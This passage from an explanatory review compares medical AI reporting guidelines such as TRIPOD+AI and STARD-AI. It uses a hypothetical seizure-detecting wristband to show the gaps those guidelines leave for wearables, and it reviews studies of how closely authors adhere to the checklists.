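TRIPOD+AI is stricter than STARD-AI about justifying the choice of performance measures. Item 12e requires a rationale for every measure and gives discrimination, calibration and clinical utility as examples. A peer reviewer could use it to ask why a paper about a seizure alarm does not report missed seizures. But the item does not define a good rationale, so a common one such as "to allow comparison with earlier studies" could satisfy it.

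TRIPOD+AI has no equivalent of STARD-AI's cross-tabulation. Without one, readers of this study can't work out sensitivity from the accuracy, specificity and number of positive windows, because of rounding. Only 180 of the 720,000 windows contain a seizure, so if the number of false positives stays the same, accuracy rounds to 99.8% whether the wristband detects all of the seizures or none.

### What neither list requires

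The next table compares the guidelines on four facts that a reader would need to judge this wristband.

| Fact | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Item 18 should reveal it, but authors need not justify it | Item 8a requires a definition of the outcome and a reason for it |
| Event-matching rule | Part of the methods under item 18, but only if the authors score events | Part of the measures under item 12e, but only if the authors score events |
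| False alarms per day | No item | No item |
| Time covered | Items 19 and 20 cover how authors handled unclear and missing results, but not the hours lost | Item 20b covers follow-up time and the amount of missing data |

Neither guideline requires event-level scoring, so a paper that scores only windows has no rule for matching detections to events to report. Both also omit the number of false alarms per day, which may determine whether a family keeps using the wristband.

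The guidelines' origins may explain these gaps. STARD-AI keeps the structure of a conventional diagnostic study, in which each person usually has one test result and one true diagnosis. TRIPOD+AI describes outcomes and predictors mostly at the level of the individual. In its second Delphi round, 26 respondents listed radiology among their fields and only five listed biomedical engineering. Collins and colleagues refer authors to TRIPOD-Cluster, an extension for grouped data, but it is mainly intended for data grouped by hospital or dataset, rather than thousands of time windows recorded from one person's wrist.

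An assessor using PROBAST+AI would probably catch more of the problem, because the tool requires a verdict. One question is "Was the predictive performance of the model evaluated appropriately", with calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples. For a paper that reports only accuracy and specificity, the answer is no. Another is whether the authors handled missing data appropriately, and they clearly did not if they discarded windows because of the movement that the device should detect. Under applicability, the assessor considers whether the outcome definition fits the intended use. A carer needs to know about seizures, so an outcome defined on ten-second windows fits poorly.

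However, the result depends on the assessor. Someone unfamiliar with wearables might accept 720,000 windows as a reasonable sample size, or not realise that heavy movement is a sign of a convulsion. PROBAST+AI does not mention false alarms per day either.

### How completely authors follow the checklists

Many papers omit a large share of the items. *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* reviewed 13 studies of the flare-ups that cough monitors are also meant to predict, and found an average TRIPOD+AI completeness of 54.3% overall and 43.3% for the results sections. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports an average of 60% across 28 studies of people with cancer.

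In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) found that machine-learning studies adhered to only 28.4% of TRIPOD+AI. Conventional models scored 38.1%, but on the older, shorter TRIPOD checklist. Both percentages are hard to compare with those of other reviews because Partheniadis and colleagues credited an item only if a paper contained every applicable part of it. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system, which should make later reviews easier to compare.

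None of this shows whether TRIPOD+AI improved anything, because 50 of the 53 COVID-19 studies appeared in 2020 or 2021, at least two years before the guideline existed.

*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality of Artificial Intelligence Prediction* (Singh, 2025) gives more direct evidence. It compared 214 abstracts about orthopaedic models from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI was published with 308 from the 18 months after.

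| Information in the abstract | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measures named | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Numbers of participants and outcome events | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Confidence intervals or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of the changes was statistically significant, but reporting may still have improved in some rows. For confidence intervals, the published counts give a change of between −9 and +5 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely. For participants and events, the range is about −1 to +16 points, so a worthwhile improvement is possible. Singh was the only rater and looked only at abstracts. Many authors in the later group had probably finished their studies before TRIPOD+AI came out, so 18 months may be too soon to see its full effect.

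The first row matters most for wearables. Nearly every abstract named a performance measure. The hypothetical wristband paper would also have met this item, because naming "accuracy" is enough. High adherence to the item therefore does not show whether the measure was suitable.

Trials of medical AI do better. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI and found that the median trial met 90% of the items, counting items that did not apply as met. Only 20% of the trials reported which version of the algorithm they used, a serious omission because an update can change a device's accuracy.

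The ten trials that reported using CONSORT-AI met a median of 96% of the items, compared with 84% for those that mentioned no guideline. The checklist may not have caused the difference, because careful authors may be more likely to use one. Completeness did not rise significantly with publication date. The review includes no trials from before CONSORT-AI, so it cannot show whether the guideline improved reporting.

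Journals could do more to enforce the guidelines. Of the 52 journals that published these trials, two required CONSORT-AI and one recommended it. Singh cites evidence that requiring checklists at submission works better than just publishing a guideline. But editors would also need to check the answers. The STARD-AI checklist quoted above, which was filled in for an acoustic study, has nine blank entries, including those for sample size, funding and the study protocol.

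### Whether wearables need their own extension

The case for an extension is that the hypothetical study could satisfy either guideline in full and still not report how many seizures the wristband missed or how often it raised a false alarm. Authors, reviewers and editors who are new to continuous monitoring may not know to include or ask for these figures. TRIPOD already has extensions for grouped data and for large language models, so there is precedent for one covering repeated measurements from wearables.

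An extension could draw on *AI-Ready Multimodal Wearable Biosensors Beyond Glucose* (Kızılkurtlu and Akpek, 2026), which proposes minimum standards for sensors that measure substances in sweat and other body fluids. A device must produce usable data for at least 90% of its intended wearing time, with failed devices and unusable periods kept in the denominator. An evaluation fails automatically if researchers treat repeated windows from one participant as independent. The wristband would fail both requirements, with 69% usable data and a confidence interval that treats windows as independent. The 90% threshold did not come from a Delphi process, and a lower figure might be acceptable for some uses, so an extension could require authors to report the percentage without setting a minimum.

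The first objection is that many guidelines already exist. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 for medical AI published between 2020 and 2025. That number is debatable, because the list includes PROBAST+AI, a tool for assessing studies rather than reporting them, and leaves out papers that are not open access. Vinay and colleagues also say that the length of STARD-AI may be a barrier to its use. A team that developed and tested a diagnostic wearable could already have to address 40 items from STARD-AI, 52 sub-items from TRIPOD+AI and 25 items from EVIDENCE, many of which overlap.

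It would also be hard to cover every device with a single checklist. Seizure researchers already have their own checklist in SzCORE, and false-alarm counts don't apply to sleep trackers. Singh's results suggest that authors largely ignore the current guidelines, so they may ignore a new one too.

Explaining how the existing items apply to wearables would take less work than writing another checklist. In October 2025, Collins said that a long explanatory paper for TRIPOD+AI was in preparation and due in 2026. That paper could specify that for a continuous monitor, "outcome events" means clinical events, and that the rationale for a performance measure must refer to the device's intended use. The wristband study would then have to report 36 seizures, not 180 positive windows, as its outcome events and justify using specificity to assess an alarm, but only if journals enforced these items.
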